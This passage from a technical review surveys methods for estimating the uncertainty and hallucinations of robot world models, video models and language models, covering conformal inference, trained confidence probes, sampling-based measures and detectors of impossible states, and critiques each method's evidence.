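The guarantee covers only the average miss rate, so misses can still occur at the worst moments. Over 1,000 steps with a 10% target, all 100 permitted misses could fall in the few seconds when the gripper passes the glass. An algorithm could also meet the target by ignoring its input and repeatedly outputting nine sets that contain everything, then one empty set. Adaptive conformal inference does much better in practice, but both methods satisfy the same guarantee.

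Holding the average very close to the target also has a drawback when the data distribution is stable. Over a million exchangeable steps, an exactly calibrated method would typically be off by about 300 misses by chance, but the bound above allows only 181. The algorithm must therefore sometimes make its sets too large after bad luck and too small after good luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that if the permitted number of excess misses grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$, a method can satisfy the long-run limit on any data and still match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Any tighter limit makes coverage at individual moments less accurate. Their algorithm uses ordinary conformal sets and departs from them only when the limit is about to be exceeded.

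Other variants respond faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter stretches of time, which imply coverage bounds if the error distribution is smooth enough. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also uses new data to revise past errors, but its guarantee still holds only as a long-run average. All of these methods need the outcome before they can adjust, and a planner comparing 100 possible movements observes the outcome of only the one it carries out.

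In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) apply adaptive conformal inference to a robot's world model. At each step, their system compares the model's predicted latent state with the one inferred from the camera, and uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction. It then looks for the most dangerous state within that radius. If that state is too dangerous, a backup policy replaces the robot's normal one.

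In a simulation, a car entered a slippery zone, absent from the training data, that made it move 1.5 times as fast. The prediction error jumped at once, and the system steered the car away from an obstacle it hit with the other methods. In a test with a real robot arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan, Cao and Bansal fed the model camera images that were ten frames old. Their system prevented twice as many failures as the next best method.

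These are good practical results, but the formal guarantee explains little of them. It combines the adaptive bound with a cap on the radius, which is set from 30 calibration trajectories. With the settings used on the real arm, the error in at least 75% of episodes exceeds the radius on at most a fraction $0.45+17/T$ of the steps, where $T$ is the number of steps in the episode. At 15 steps a second, this allows misses on up to 56% of the steps in a ten-second episode, and a single miss can be enough to drop a tomato.

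Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. They also note that the cap on the radius still assumes exchangeable trajectories. This assumption can fail when the backup policy takes over, because the arm then makes recovery movements that the calibration data may not contain.

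## Confidence scores trained from a model's past errors

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a single threshold, so a wet pear gets the same size disc as a dry one unless something else estimates which grasp is harder to predict. A second neural network can learn to do this. The engineer runs the world model on recorded episodes, compares each prediction with what happened, and trains the second network to predict the difference. Once trained, this network uses only the prediction and the inputs behind it, so a planner can get the score before the gripper moves.

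The second network adds little computation because it can use features the world model already computes. Like a conformal threshold, its score can reflect mistakes that every posterior sample shares. If a video model always shows wet pears staying in the gripper, training the second network on recordings of dropped pears would teach it to give such videos a low score. However, the score doesn't distinguish uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

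### How C3 works

In December 2025, Mei and colleagues applied this idea to video in a method called C3. It adds a small network, called a probe, to a diffusion model that predicts video from robot actions. Training works like this:

1. Compress a real clip into its latent representation and mix in a random amount of noise.
2. Have the video model predict the direction that leads back to the clean latent, and compare it with the true direction. The error in this direction is proportional to the error in the latent, so there is no need to generate a whole video.
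3. Label each element of the latent 1 if its error is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$, and 0 if it is larger.
4. Give the probe the features from the video model's next-to-last layer, along with the action and the noise level. Train it with a proper scoring rule to predict the probability that each label is 1.

A frame of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 4,096 latent elements, and the probe outputs a probability for each one.

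Mei and colleagues built three variants. The fixed-scale variant uses the Brier score and a single $\varepsilon$ chosen before training. The multi-class variant divides the possible errors into ranges and predicts the probability of each, with cross-entropy as the loss. The continuous-scale variant takes $\varepsilon$ as an input, so a user can change it after training. During training, this variant receives an $\varepsilon$ drawn at random from 28 values between 0.1 and 1.

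The probe's training doesn't change the video model's weights, so it shouldn't affect the videos. Measured video quality differed only slightly, presumably by chance: structural similarity was 0.76 with the probe and 0.75 without it, PSNR was 18.6 and 18.4 decibels, and LPIPS was 0.28 in both cases. Letting the probe's training update the video model too took more computation and changed the calibration error by only about 0.005.

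C3 displays the probabilities as a heat map. It encodes plain red, green and blue frames into the latent space, blends them according to the confidence, and decodes the blend. In one test, the robot reaches for a pot and the video model generates a nonexistent green object in its gripper. In another, the robot picks up a carrot that appears from nowhere. The heat map marks both objects in red, as uncertain. These examples are encouraging because the errors closely resemble the phantom grasp from WorldOracle, but a few selected videos don't show how often C3 detects such errors.

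### Good calibration with a weak link to error

Mei and colleagues tested C3 on two public collections of robot recordings. Bridge shows a WidowX arm in 24 environments, and DROID shows a Panda arm from several cameras. On 110 test trajectories from Bridge, all three variants had low calibration errors, and the fixed-scale one did best. On 83 trajectories from DROID, the continuous-scale variant had an expected calibration error of 0.073, meaning its stated confidence was off by about 7 percentage points on average. Its maximum calibration error was 0.174. For very small $\varepsilon$, the stated confidence tended to be too low, which is usually the safer error.

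The confidence was much less informative about the size of individual errors. A useful score should have a strong negative correlation with error. On Bridge, the correlation was −0.373 for the fixed-scale variant and −0.172 for the continuous-scale one, and on DROID it was −0.149. The multi-class variant initially had a positive correlation, so higher confidence went with larger errors. Mei and colleagues explain that most errors are small, so the probe was trained on too few large ones. When they limited the ranges to errors of up to 0.2, the correlation became −0.130.

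All these negative correlations are statistically significant, but with thousands of elements in every frame, even a weak correlation can be significant. Judging by the squared correlations, the score accounts for roughly 14% of the variation in error for the fixed-scale variant on Bridge and 3% for the continuous-scale one.

Calibration can be good despite this, because it compares averages over large groups. Suppose a pear covers 1% of the latent elements, and the probe gives every element a confidence of 95%. If 95% of the background elements are accurate but only half of the pear's are, overall accuracy is 94.55%. The calibration error is then only 0.45 percentage points, even though the confidence for the pear is 45 percentage points too high.

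But a weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the probabilities are wrong. A forecaster who knew the exact bias of many coins, with chances of heads ranging from 85% to 95%, would be perfectly calibrated. Yet the forecasts would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the individual tosses, because most of the variation is luck. Some of C3's weak correlation may have a similar cause. Calculating the calibration error only for elements that cover the gripper and the object it handles would be a much more relevant test for a planner.

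Mei and colleagues also compared C3 with the variance among several videos generated from the same input. The variance had a correlation of 0.42 with error, slightly stronger than C3's −0.36 in that comparison. The signs differ because variance measures uncertainty and C3 measures confidence. C3's advantage is that it needs less computation, because it doesn't require the additional videos. The raw diffusion noise, used as a measure of uncertainty, had almost no correlation with error (−0.01).

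C3's results come from a fairly small video model. Its transformer has 49 layers and a width of 512, or roughly 200 million weights by the usual count. Later work has tried similar predictors on models with billions of weights.

### What the later methods predict

*ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a C3-style probe to decide which recordings a world model should train on. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores whole stretches of video so that a robot's policy learns less from unreliable ones. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents LucidWM, a method in which the world model learns how much experience supports each prediction, without using error labels.

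| Method | What gets a score | What the score learns from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Each latent element | Whether its error is below a threshold | Calibration error of 0.073 on DROID |
| ConfAL-WM | Each of 640 patches in a frame | Whether its average error is below a threshold | Better training data when only 10% of the pool is used |
| HaWMPO | Each group of eight frames | Four measures, three of which compare the video with a recording | Average success of 63.7% in simulation, up from 60.9% |
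| LucidWM | Each predicted step | How much training data supports it | Alarm before all 20 simulated falls |

#### Choosing training data

ConfAL-WM adds a probe with 8.2 million weights to EVAC, a world model with 2.33 billion. The probe is about 0.35% of the model's size, so the approach is practical at foundation-model scale. The probe scores patches instead of single latent elements, and averaging over each patch probably makes its task easier. Across 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, predicted risk correlated with actual error at 0.54 for patches and about 0.6 for whole frames and episodes.

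The probe was less precise about where the errors were. The 5% of patches with the highest predicted risk included only about 22% of the 5% with the worst actual errors. That is over four times better than chance, but a planner that checked only those patches would miss most of the worst errors.

To choose training data, Liu and colleagues use the probe to score one episode from each task. They then take more episodes from tasks with higher predicted risk, giving them up to eight times the weight of the lowest-risk task, and pick the episodes within each task at random. With a tenth of the available recordings, weighting tasks by risk instead of equally raised a score for image reconstruction from 0.63 to 0.70 and one for robot motion from 0.17 to 0.25. Scores for scene consistency and meaning also improved.

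With more data, the advantage was less clear. At 20% of the recordings, equal weighting did better on three of the four scores, and at 40% the probe's choice did better on three. Each result comes from a single short training run, so some of the reversals may be noise. In longer training at 40%, the probe's choice beat random selection and several scoring models on seven of nine more detailed measures.

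Liu and colleagues also tried selecting the individual recordings on which the model's actual error was largest, which did worse than their method on eight of the nine measures. This doesn't show that a forecast of the error contains more information than the error itself. Their method spreads its choices across tasks, so the variety of the selected data may explain the difference. Selecting by actual error can also favour random events, such as a slippery pear falling one way or the other, where another recording teaches the model little.

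#### Discounting imagined success

HaWMPO addresses the risk that a robot's policy trained inside a world model can earn rewards for successes that the world model wrongly predicts. Its world model, a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, predicts eight frames at a time. A separate network receives those frames, the actions, the current camera image and the first image of the episode, and outputs a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1. This network doesn't use the world model's internal features, so engineers could train one even for a video model whose weights they can't access.

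The training labels combine four measures. Three compare the generated frames with a recording, by their features, their depth and the movement in them. The fourth rates picture quality without a recording. During policy training, the score reduces the reward $R$ to

$$(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha=0.3$ and a hallucination score of 0.5, a success counts for 0.85 instead of 1. A reward of zero stays zero, so the method can discount an invented success but can't repair the opposite error, in which the world model shows a good grasp failing.

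People labelled 50 groups of frames and judged that 18 contained hallucinations. The network ranked a hallucinated group above a sound one 94% of the time (95% confidence interval 86% to 99%). Ranking by picture quality alone did so 31% of the time, worse than guessing. This is direct evidence that a clean picture is a poor reason to trust a prediction. It is therefore odd that picture quality makes up a quarter of the training target.

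Chen and colleagues then trained policies on three groups of simulated tasks, with and without the hallucination score. Adding the score raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on tasks about spatial arrangement and from 49.6% to 52.2% on tasks with different objects, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on tasks with different goals. A stronger penalty raised success on the tasks with different goals to 66.2%, but they chose that penalty by its results on the evaluation tasks, which makes the improvement less convincing.

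On a real G1 robot, the policy trained with the score succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for WoVR, the earlier world-model method that HaWMPO extends. A difference of three attempts could easily be luck. The evidence that using the network produces a better policy is weaker than the evidence from human labels that it detects hallucinations.

### Confidence and guessing in language models

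The same method works for language models, where errors are often easier to label. The developer has a model answer many questions, marks the answers right or wrong, and trains the model to predict the marks. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. The estimates were good on the kinds of question used in training and partly generalized to new tasks, but they were less well calibrated there.

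A model can also state its confidence as part of the answer. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, also in 2022, fine-tuned GPT-3 to do this for arithmetic, and its stated confidence stayed moderately calibrated when the type of problem changed. Without suitable training, a stated percentage may be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. The chatbot that gave the wrong formula for sulphuric acid, for example, stated 100% confidence in it.

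Even a model with a good internal confidence estimate may not use it to decide whether to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests this by letting models decline to answer factual questions on more than 40 topics. When it launched that November, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

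The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the number of questions it either gets wrong or declines to answer. A model with a lower rate can still be wrong in a larger share of the answers it gives. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets five wrong and declines five. Its hallucination rate is 50%, but only five of its 95 answers (about 5%) are wrong. Another model answers 40 correctly, gets six wrong and declines 54. Its rate is 10%, but six of its 46 answers (about 13%) are wrong.

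Scoring partly explains why models guess. If a test counts only correct answers, a guess with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer gains nothing. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and answering raises the average score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. For this reason, Artificial Analysis reports a net score as well as accuracy. In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991, so memorising the public questions can't explain much of the result.

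A video model usually can't withhold a prediction. Given a list of arm movements and a pear unlike the objects in its training data, it still generates a video, so a planner needs a separate score to identify when that video is unreliable.

### Errors of a new kind

The main objection to all these predictors is that they learn from errors a model has already made. If every training recording shows dry fruit, no label records how accurately the model predicts a grasp on wet fruit. A wet pear that looks dry will probably get the same high confidence as a dry one. If the pear looks unfamiliar, the probe receives features unlike any in its training, and its output could be high or low. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that C3's theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution. Even there, the proof assumes the probe reaches the best possible solution.

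They tested C3 outside that distribution with 50 recordings from a real WidowX arm in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five changes:

- unfamiliar objects in the background, such as a skeleton;
- coloured lighting;
- extra clutter;
- new target objects, or objects in new positions;
- a towel, soft toy or other light object attached to the gripper.

The expected calibration error was 0.10 and the maximum calibration error was 0.17, only slightly worse than under familiar conditions. Under extreme lighting, the video model changed the scene's colours to more familiar ones, and the heat map showed high uncertainty in the areas it had changed. These results count against the strongest version of the objection, that a trained score is worthless as soon as conditions change at all.

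However, these changes mostly affected how the scene looked. Mei and colleagues chose gripper attachments that wouldn't noticeably alter how the robot moved. A pear with an invisible film of water is the opposite case, since it looks like a dry pear but behaves differently. The experiment also measured calibration over whole frames, which can hide overconfidence about one small object. It didn't measure how reliably the score separates familiar from unfamiliar scenes.

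ConfAL-WM provides evidence that even a modest change from the training data can make a confidence probe overconfident. On single denoising steps from held-out episodes, Liu and colleagues' probe had a calibration error of 0.006. On fully generated rollouts, it was noticeably overconfident about latent errors at the thresholds that mattered most. The robot and tasks were the same, but the probe had trained on real clips with added noise, while a generated video accumulates errors over many denoising steps and several rounds of prediction.

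C3 also trains on single steps, yet it was well calibrated on the videos it generated, so this failure isn't inevitable. But the calibration can be fragile. In one experiment, Mei and colleagues produced the confidence maps using diffusion forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level. The expected calibration error rose to 0.33 because the confidence became far too low.

C3 and ConfAL-WM share another weakness that would be easier to fix. Both train their probes on recordings that the video model also trains on, where its errors are usually smaller than on new recordings, so the probes may learn to predict errors that are too small. An engineer could train the video model on one part of the data and collect error labels from the rest, preferably from complete rollouts. This leaves less data for the video model, which is a problem when a robot has only a couple of thousand episodes,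 but even a small separate set could be used to recalibrate the scores. Conformal prediction could do this by using the probe's predicted error as an estimate of difficulty, which it can't supply itself.

LucidWM avoids error labels and tries to measure directly how much experience supports a prediction. It works with world models whose latent consists of categories, for example 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Instead of only a probability for each value, the model outputs an amount of evidence for it. If $S$ is the total evidence and $W$ is a fixed constant, the doubt about a prediction is

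$$u=\frac{W}{W+S}$$

With $W=2$, eight units of evidence give a doubt of 0.2, and no evidence gives a doubt of 1. Training rewards accurate predictions but also pushes the evidence towards zero, so ideally the evidence stays high only for combinations of situation and action that appear in the data. Wen and colleagues prove that in a table with a separate entry for each combination, the evidence under Bayes' rule equals the number of times the combination occurred. The proof doesn't apply to a neural network, which shares its weights between combinations, so only experiments can show whether the network's doubt falls as a combination appears more often in the data.

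LucidWM also carries doubt forward through a rollout. It gives a step with doubt $u$ a trust of roughly $1-u$ and multiplies these values across steps. After three steps with a doubt of 0.02 and one with a doubt of 0.4, the trust is about 0.56, and no later step can raise it. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that C3 may lose track of an uncertain region once it leaves the model's short history, and carrying doubt forward addresses this problem. After a phantom grasp, each later frame of the gripper carrying the pear may look like a sensible continuation of the one before. A score for single frames could then recover, even though the rollout depends on a grasp that never happened.

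Wen and colleagues tested LucidWM in four small world models. They trained agents in a maze with one room sealed off, then opened the door. The new room had the same walls as the rest of the maze, in an unfamiliar layout. LucidWM gave a frame from the new room a higher doubt score than a familiar frame 77% to 96% of the time, depending on the world model. On DreamerV3, one of the four, an ensemble of three separately trained models did so only 21% of the time, so it usually rated the new room as more familiar than the old ones. Several networks fitted to DreamerV3's features also scored below 50%.

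In a simulated running task, LucidWM's doubt score raised an alarm before each of 20 falls, typically four steps ahead, whereas the entropy of the same predictions raised none. The accumulated trust also helped identify inaccurate steps within rollouts. Among steps equally far into the future, discarding the least trusted fifth reduced the average error of the rest by 11%, compared with 6.8% using only each step's own doubt and 3.6% using entropy. But when all steps were compared together, discarding the latest ones worked about as well as discarding the least trusted. A planner that just uses short rollouts would therefore get much of the same benefit.

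These are good results for a method that adds no parameters and no passes through the network. They don't show that measuring evidence works better than predicting errors, because none of the 17 rival scores was a C3-style probe. The experiments also cover only simulated control tasks and games. Cosmos 3 and similar video models denoise continuous latents and have no categories to count evidence for, so they would need an equivalent method. Even then, the evidence would reflect only distinctions that the model makes. If a wet pear looks exactly like the thousands of dry ones in the training data, LucidWM would treat it as familiar and assign low uncertainty.

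## Disagreement among samples and other internal signals

A confidence score trained on recorded errors may miss new kinds of error. Measuring disagreement among samples requires no error labels. The planner runs the model several times on the same input with different random seeds and measures how much the results differ. If half the videos show the pear in the gripper and half show it on the table, the outcome of the grasp is uncertain. It is hard to decide which differences matter, because two videos of the same successful grasp can differ in almost every pixel.

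### Counting meanings

Text has the same problem, since a language model can phrase one answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, addressed it with *semantic entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the meaning of an answer is:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from one model.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers share a meaning if each implies the other, which a smaller language model checks.
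3. Add up the probabilities within each group and calculate the entropy of the groups.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three answers is 1.36 bits, but it falls to 0.47 bits when the first two are grouped because they mean the same thing.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question. A wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for both the entropy of the exact wordings and a classifier trained on the model's internal features. The classifier also got worse on questions unlike those in its training, where a method without labels should have an advantage.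 Grouping answers by meaning sometimes fails. When the model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as different meanings and flagged the answer as uncertain.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues that semantic entropy lacked a proper theoretical grounding, and derives it as a measure of *aleatoric* uncertainty. This view and that of Farquhar and colleagues, who attribute the errors semantic entropy detects to a lack of knowledge, can both be right. All the samples come from one set of weights, so the usual decomposition has no disagreement between models to count as epistemic. But training on a proper scoring rule rewards a language model for spreading probability over several answers when it hasn't learned which is correct. The spread of its answers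 therefore mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

*SeSE* (2025) calls semantic entropy the gold standard for language models but criticises it for ignoring how meanings relate to each other. If one answer puts the pear on the table, another on the table's edge and a third in the gripper, semantic entropy treats all three as equally different.

### Comparing an image with its prompt

*Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) also compares meanings, but its method for images, PUNC, needs only one sample. A vision-language model captions the generated image, and PUNC compares the caption with the prompt. If the caption omits part of the prompt, the generator may not have learned how to draw it, so PUNC measures epistemic uncertainty using *recall*, the share of the prompt that reappears in the caption. If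 the caption includes things that aren't in the prompt, the prompt was probably vague, so PUNC measures aleatoric uncertainty using *precision*, the share of the caption that matches the prompt.

Franchi and colleagues compared PUNC with generating two images and measuring how much they differ. They tested four image generators on ordinary prompts and on descriptions of microscope images, which they expected to be unfamiliar to the generators. The best version of PUNC rated the microscope prompt as more uncertain 91% of the time. The two-image comparison did so 47% of the time with a pixel measure and 24% with LPIPS. Measured by LPIPS, the generators usually produced more similar images for the microscope prompts than for the ordinary ones. This may be because microscope images look alike, but it shows that similar samples don't always mean the generator knows the subject.

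PUNC's results on vague prompts are less convincing than they look. Its precision score separated prompts such as "An image of a fish" from detailed ones almost perfectly, but a five-word prompt would score low anyway, because it lacks most of the words in any long caption. On prompts with spelling and grammar mistakes, the same score did worse than guessing.

PUNC also measures how well a video matches its prompt, while a planner needs to know whether the predicted outcome would really happen. If a video model is prompted to show a robot picking up a pear and generates a phantom grasp, the caption will match the prompt and PUNC will report low uncertainty.

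### A hundred videos for one prompt

In October 2025, two months before C3, Mei and colleagues published S-QUBED, which applies sampling to video. The paper describes it as the first method for measuring the uncertainty of video models. It works like this:

1. A language model turns the user's prompt into ten more detailed ones. "A cat doing something" might become "a cat licking its paws before turning to the camera".
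2. An embedding model converts each detailed prompt into a list of numbers, which S-QUBED reduces to fewer dimensions and treats as a direction in space.
3. S-QUBED fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution to the ten directions. This is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, with a density proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot x}$, where $\mu$ is the average direction and $\kappa$ is larger when the directions are more tightly bunched. Its entropy is the aleatoric uncertainty.
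4. The video model generates ten videos from each detailed prompt.
5. A video embedding model converts these into directions too. S-QUBED fits a separate distribution to each group of ten and averages the ten entropies. This average is the epistemic uncertainty.

The total uncertainty is the sum of the two. Mei and colleagues tested S-QUBED on NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2, with prompts from two captioned-video datasets, Panda-70M and VidGen-1M. They measured accuracy as the CLIP similarity between the generated videos and the real one. Kendall's rank correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was negative in every test, as it should be. The table gives the confidence level at which each correlation differs from zero.

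| Estimate | Panda-70M | VidGen-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 99% | 89.9% |
| Aleatoric | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| Epistemic | 98.3% | 91.7% |

Only two of the six levels reach the usual 95%, and the levels don't show how strong the correlations are. The complete dataset has about 40,000 videos, 100 for each of 400 prompts. If each collection supplied half of the dataset, a rank correlation of about −0.08 would be enough to reach 89.9%, and about −0.12 would be enough for 99%.

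Another weakness of the separate tests is that they assume S-QUBED's split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is at least roughly right. Mei and colleagues used S-QUBED's own estimates to select prompts with very low epistemic uncertainty for testing the aleatoric estimate, and prompts with very low aleatoric uncertainty for testing the epistemic one.

Generating 100 videos at 35 passes each takes 3,500 passes through the network, twice as many as the Bayesian planner described earlier needed for one action sequence. Mei and colleagues acknowledge the computational overhead, and they couldn't test Google's Veo 3 because they could generate at most 20 videos a month with it. Ten videos per action sequence would be enough for a robot's planner, because it specifies exact arm movements and a language model has no details to add.

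### What the two entropies leave out

Write $\ell$ for the user's prompt, $Z$ for the detailed prompt and $V$ for the video. S-QUBED relies on the equation

$$h(V\mid \ell)=h(V\mid Z)+h(Z\mid \ell)$$

where $h$ is entropy. The chain rule for entropy gives a further term:

$$h(V\mid \ell)=h(V\mid Z)+h(Z\mid \ell)-h(Z\mid V,\ell)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the detailed prompt that remains once the video is known. A video's probability density is a sum over all the detailed prompts that could have led to it, but the published proof drops the last term by replacing this sum, inside the logarithm, with the contribution of a single detailed prompt. The result is the joint entropy of the video and the detailed prompt, not the entropy of the video. The proof therefore implicitly assumes that $h(Z\mid V,\ell)$ is zero. For discrete outcomes, this means that each video could have come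 from only one detailed prompt.

Suppose "put the fruit away" becomes "put the ripe pear in the bowl" or "put the unripe pear in the bowl" with equal probability, and both lead to the same video. S-QUBED's equation gives one bit of total uncertainty, even though the video is certain. With continuous embeddings, the missing term can also be negative, so the sum can be too low or too high. The ranking of prompts may not change much if the term is about the same for all of them, but the sum isn't the total uncertainty that the paper defines.

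Physical randomness causes a more serious problem for world models. Mei and colleagues list it among the sources of uncertainty, but their decomposition can only count it as epistemic. If a perfect model gets a fully detailed prompt about rolling a fair die, its videos will show all six faces. S-QUBED would classify this spread as epistemic, although no amount of training data would remove it. Veo 3.1, whose 32 die rolls in CaliBench all landed on the same face, would appear to have much less epistemic uncertainty. An engineer who collected data wherever this estimate was high would therefore keep collecting videos of random events such as die rolls.

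### Three failures and three signals

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for signals in a world model that predicts the effects of actions. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking robots, mazes and Atari games. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten. The tokenizer has about 100 million of the parameters, and most of the rest are in a dynamics network that predicts the next latent by flow matching.

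They distinguish three types of hallucination by where in the model the error arises:

- *Perceptual hallucination* happens in the tokenizer, before the model has predicted anything. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it may reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- *Action-marginalized hallucination* happens when the dynamics network largely ignores the action. The video looks plausible but would have been nearly the same for any other movement.
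- *Scene-diverging hallucination* develops over a rollout, when something physically implausible happens. In the game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

They then propose three signals that need neither labels nor extra training.

The **re-encoding residual** measures how much a predicted latent $\hat z$ changes when the tokenizer decodes it into a picture and encodes that picture again. It is the distance between the two latents, $\lVert \hat z-\text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z))\rVert$. The latent of a corrupted scene tends to change in this process.

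**Flow instability** measures how much the dynamics network's estimate of the finished latent still changes during the second half of denoising. This takes almost no extra computation, because the network makes these estimates anyway.

**Variance across noise seeds** measures how much the next latent varies when the model starts from different noise with the same history and action, which requires running the model several times.

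All three signals rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each one by $m$, the typical change in the latent from one step to the next. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each corrected signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error, which they measured against a baseline that repeats the last real frame.

This is much stronger than C3's correlations with error, but the correction for motion makes it hard to interpret. If a scene barely moves, repeating the last frame is almost perfect, so the model can hardly beat that baseline and tends to score badly. Dividing by a small $m$ also makes the signal large. The corrected signal would therefore correlate with bad scores even if the uncorrected signal contained no information.

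A second test supports this concern. Hansen and Wang checked how often each signal ranks a task with a hallucination problem above one without. They counted a task as "actions ignored" if shuffling the actions raises the prediction error by 10% or less, and as "scene divergent" if the rollouts are no better than the repeated frame.

| Signal | Actions ignored | Scene divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding residual | 88.7% | 91.9% |
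| Flow instability | 86.8% | 93.9% |
| Variance across seeds | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| Flow instability, uncorrected | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Scene motion alone | 80.3% | 92.7% |

For scene divergence, the amount of motion works about as well as the signals. For ignored actions, the signals do add information.

Both tests also compare sequences or averages from 200 different tasks, so a signal can do well by separating easy tasks from hard ones. A planner usually has to choose between rollouts for a single task. If $m$ is an average for the whole task, dividing by it doesn't change the order of the rollouts.

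### Is hallucination a shortage of data?

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is primarily a data coverage problem, happening mostly for situations and actions that are rare in the training data. To test this, they changed the data and kept the architecture fixed.

In MMBench2, the 20 tasks with the most frames supply 26% of the training data and the 20 with the fewest supply 0.7%. Training for longer with equal weight on every task improved all three signals and brought rollouts 0.88 decibels closer to the real video. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, but it was only 0.42 decibels when the tokenizer alone got equal weighting and the dynamics network trained for just as long on the usual mixture. About half of the improvement therefore seems to come from weighting tasks equally in the dynamics network's data.

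They also used the re-encoding residual to decide what new data to collect. The program rolls out candidate sequences of movements in the world model, picks the one with the highest residual, carries it out in the simulator and records the result. They collected 50 such episodes for each of the ten held-back tasks and fine-tuned the model on these episodes. The table compares this method with other ways of collecting the same amount of data. Planning scores run from 0 to 1, and random movements without a planner score 0.118.

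| Data for fine-tuning | Rollouts, compared with repeating a frame | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Robot does nothing | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random movements | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| High re-encoding residual | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Data collected using the signal was almost as useful as an expert's, so the signal has practical value even if it is a doubtful measure of error. But each planning score averages only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Surprisingly, fine-tuning on random movements greatly improved the predictions but made planning worse than it was without fine-tuning.

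The evidence is strongest for perceptual hallucination. On the held-back tasks, the original tokenizer reconstructed frames at about 17 decibels, and fine-tuning the dynamics network alone barely improved the rollouts. Four general-purpose tokenizers, trained on far more varied data, reconstructed the same frames at 32 to 37 decibels without fine-tuning.

The claim that coverage is the *main* cause goes further than the experiments support. Hansen and Wang didn't vary the size or design of the dynamics network, so their results don't show how much hallucination a better one would have avoided. Some errors have other causes. In CaliBench, lowering a sampling setting on one model made its outcomes less bunched without any new data. And more recordings wouldn't show which pears will slip if the camera can't detect the water on them.

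Hansen and Wang tested only one model, with 350 million parameters, on simulated tasks. They acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to models with billions of parameters or to real robots, which have noisy sensors and see only part of the scene. The largest version of Cosmos 3 is about 180 times the size of their model.

### Detecting states that cannot happen

If an error produces an impossible scene, one prediction may be enough to detect it. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to recognise which states can follow the present one. It adds noise to the latent of the next frame in a real transition, then trains the network to find the direction back to the clean latent. Training uses neither the world model's predictions nor error labels.

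The network estimates how far and in what direction each part of a predicted latent should move to make the latent a valid next state. If the only valid value of some number is 5 and the world model predicts 5.3, the ideal correction is −0.3. The total size of the corrections indicates whether the prediction is a hallucination, and their size in each patch of the image shows where the problem is. Applying the corrections may partly repair the prediction.

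Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on DINO-WM, the world model from Mittal and Gupta's experiment, in two simulated navigation tasks. They counted the half of the predictions with the larger errors as wrong. MEND gave a wrong prediction a higher score than a right one 80% of the time in one task and 69% in the other, compared with 65% and 63% for a simple Gaussian model of valid states. It found the faulty patches well, but applying the corrections reduced the error by only 6.4% and 3.0%. The network has 10.3 million parameters and uses about half as much computation as one prediction, much less than generating extra samples would.

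MEND's score doesn't take the action into account. Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish states that no action could produce, such as a wall dissolving, from states that are possible but wouldn't follow from the action taken. They also checked whether the action explained the predicted change, but this did no better than guessing, because wrong predictions were generally consistent with the action too.

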